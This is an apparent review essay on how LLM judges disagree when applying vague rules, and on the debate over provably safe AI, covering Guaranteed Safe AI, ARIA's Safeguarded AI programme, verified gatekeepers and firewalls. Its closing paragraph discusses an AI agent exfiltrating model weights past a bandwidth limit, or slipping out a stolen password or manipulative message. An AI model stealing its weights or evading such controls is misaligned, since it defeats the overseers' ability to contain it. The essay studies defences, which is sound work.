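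*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity, where a term has more than one meaning, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is not. Policy writers can remove an ambiguity by choosing one meaning. Vagueness is harder to remove, because even a policy that clearly defines "harmful content" may leave open whether a particular post is harmful enough to delete.

#### Disagreement caused by the judge

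In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) found a way to detect judges' errors without knowing the right answers. They wrote pairs of rules for support conversations in which both rules had the same meaning, such as a requirement to do something and a ban on not doing it. If a judge gives different verdicts on a conversation under the two versions, at least one verdict must be wrong, however vague the rule is.

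Six inexpensive models from three companies did this in 11% to 15% of cases, so at least 5% of their verdicts on these rules were wrong. The true rate may be much higher, since the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake on both versions. Under one Korean rule, a counsellor must not end the conversation without summarising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, then marked this as a violation.

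Repeating a request would seldom have corrected a model's mistakes. When the researchers repeated the same requests, five of the six models agreed closely with their own earlier verdicts (a kappa of at least 0.85), so most of their mistakes were probably not random. Simpler wording is a better remedy, because models disagreed far more over negations, conditions and exceptions than over plain requirements. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of the pairs in a set of constructed cases. But Claude had drafted all the test materials, which may have favoured Claude models.

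#### What clearer wording achieves

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying vague criteria reduces disagreement among judges, using five model judges and three benchmarks that had human ratings. A model rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On a benchmark of news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Rewriting other criteria had little effect.

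But the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't detectably improve. On the other two benchmarks, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. When a model rewrites a vague criterion, it has to choose a reading, and this procedure gives it no information about which reading people intended.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests why models can agree with each other and still differ from people. The model judges came closest to human raters on criteria that described something visible in the text. They did worse where the raters seemed to rely on unwritten conventions, such as marking an essay by the standard of other language learners. There, the models all erred in the same direction, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error.

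Policy writers can look for such gaps by testing a policy on concrete cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a policy as ambiguous to the extent that people with different interests would disagree about which actions comply with it. It includes a prompt for having a model write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. The policy's writer can use these scenarios to decide which version is right before any judge applies it.

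Han and Kim had also hoped to use programs to check some criteria. They offered four simple checks, for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and overlap with the source text. The model that sorted the criteria matched none of the 75 to any of these checks. Other programs might have covered some of them, but such simple checks can evidently replace little in ordinary rubrics.

### The dispute over proving AI systems safe

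FormalJudge examines what an agent has already done. A more ambitious proposal is to prove before an AI system acts that its actions will be safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
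- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model doesn't have to predict everything, provided that its assumptions are cautious. For example, the specification for a warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second might be that it must never touch a person while moving. The world model assumes that people approach at no more than 2 metres per second, that the robot reacts within 0.1 seconds, and that its brakes then stop it within another second. The robot travels up to 0.2 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, and a person can cover 2.2 metres in the same time. If the robot always brakes when someone comes within 3.5 metres, a verifier can prove that it will stop before touching them, because the two together cover at most 3.4 metres.

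The proof covers every path a person might take without predicting any of them. But if someone runs at 3 metres per second, the combined distance is 4.5 metres and the guarantee no longer holds. It also fails if dust covers the robot's sensor.

#### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued that this approach will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and engineers can't be sure that the symbols match the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, flawless software would remove only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

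Dickson also thinks the worst threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, researchers would need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point.

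A proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine follows that design. Someone has to inspect the hardware and keep checking it for tampering.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the three-part scheme moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing possible dangers and examining each one directly. He also thinks the models themselves are far too large for current verification tools.

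#### Omohundro's reply

Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, agreed with many of Dickson's points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify whatever systems already exist. The halting problem rules out a procedure that can verify every program, but engineers can still write a program together with a proof.

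He also argued that a proof doesn't require a full simulation. His example is a weight on a spring. Let m be its mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting point and v the speed. The energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The spring pulls the weight back with force kx, so m × dv/dt = −kx. The energy E therefore changes at the rate v × (m × dv/dt + kx), which is zero. Since E stays constant, we know without calculating the weight's path that x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight will never move more than 20 centimetres from its resting point.

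This works because a simple quantity stays constant, and critics doubted that anyone would find such a quantity for a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict, and proposed to constrain them from outside. Computers, networks and laboratory machines would carry out an AI's request only if it came with a proof that the action obeys set rules. The AI would have to find the proof, which a simple checker could then confirm.

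That arrangement looks more practical now than when they debated it, because AI systems have since written very large machine-checked proofs. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proving. His main doubts were about models of the physical world and the definition of harm, neither of which is needed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

#### Where the field stands

ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally hoped to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in the physical economy, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones for the programme was no longer worthwhile. His leading candidate for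 a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan from May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and puts cybersecurity first. This has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. The programme still aims to move on to energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems.

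Ammann also accepts part of the critics' case. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine them carefully. One of the plan's examples is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Someone still has to decide what counts as harmful and whether doing nothing is the right comparison.

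Other security experts see formal verification as useful but not as the top priority. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a panel rated possible areas of work. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance and was not among the ten most cost-effective. The report argues that formal verification can't remove every risk, but that proving even just the properties people can define exactly would leave AI agents fewer weaknesses to exploit.

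Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software as one safeguard among several, and Dickson wants developers to keep verifying code. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the danger from AI can be described in measurable terms.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for people, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of provable safety point to a narrower guarantee, that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. Engineers could state that requirement as a list of sequences and prove that the machine's software rejects every order that matches one. This would stop someone from ordering smallpox by its known sequence, but not from ordering a new virus that isn't on the list.

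Gekker and colleagues suggest verified limits on how much data an AI agent on a company's network can send out. If a model's files take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, stealing them through that connection would take almost three years. The limit works because theft of a large file can be measured in bytes. But a stolen password or a message that tricks an employee needs only a few hundred bytes, so a person or another model would still have to judge what the agent is sending.
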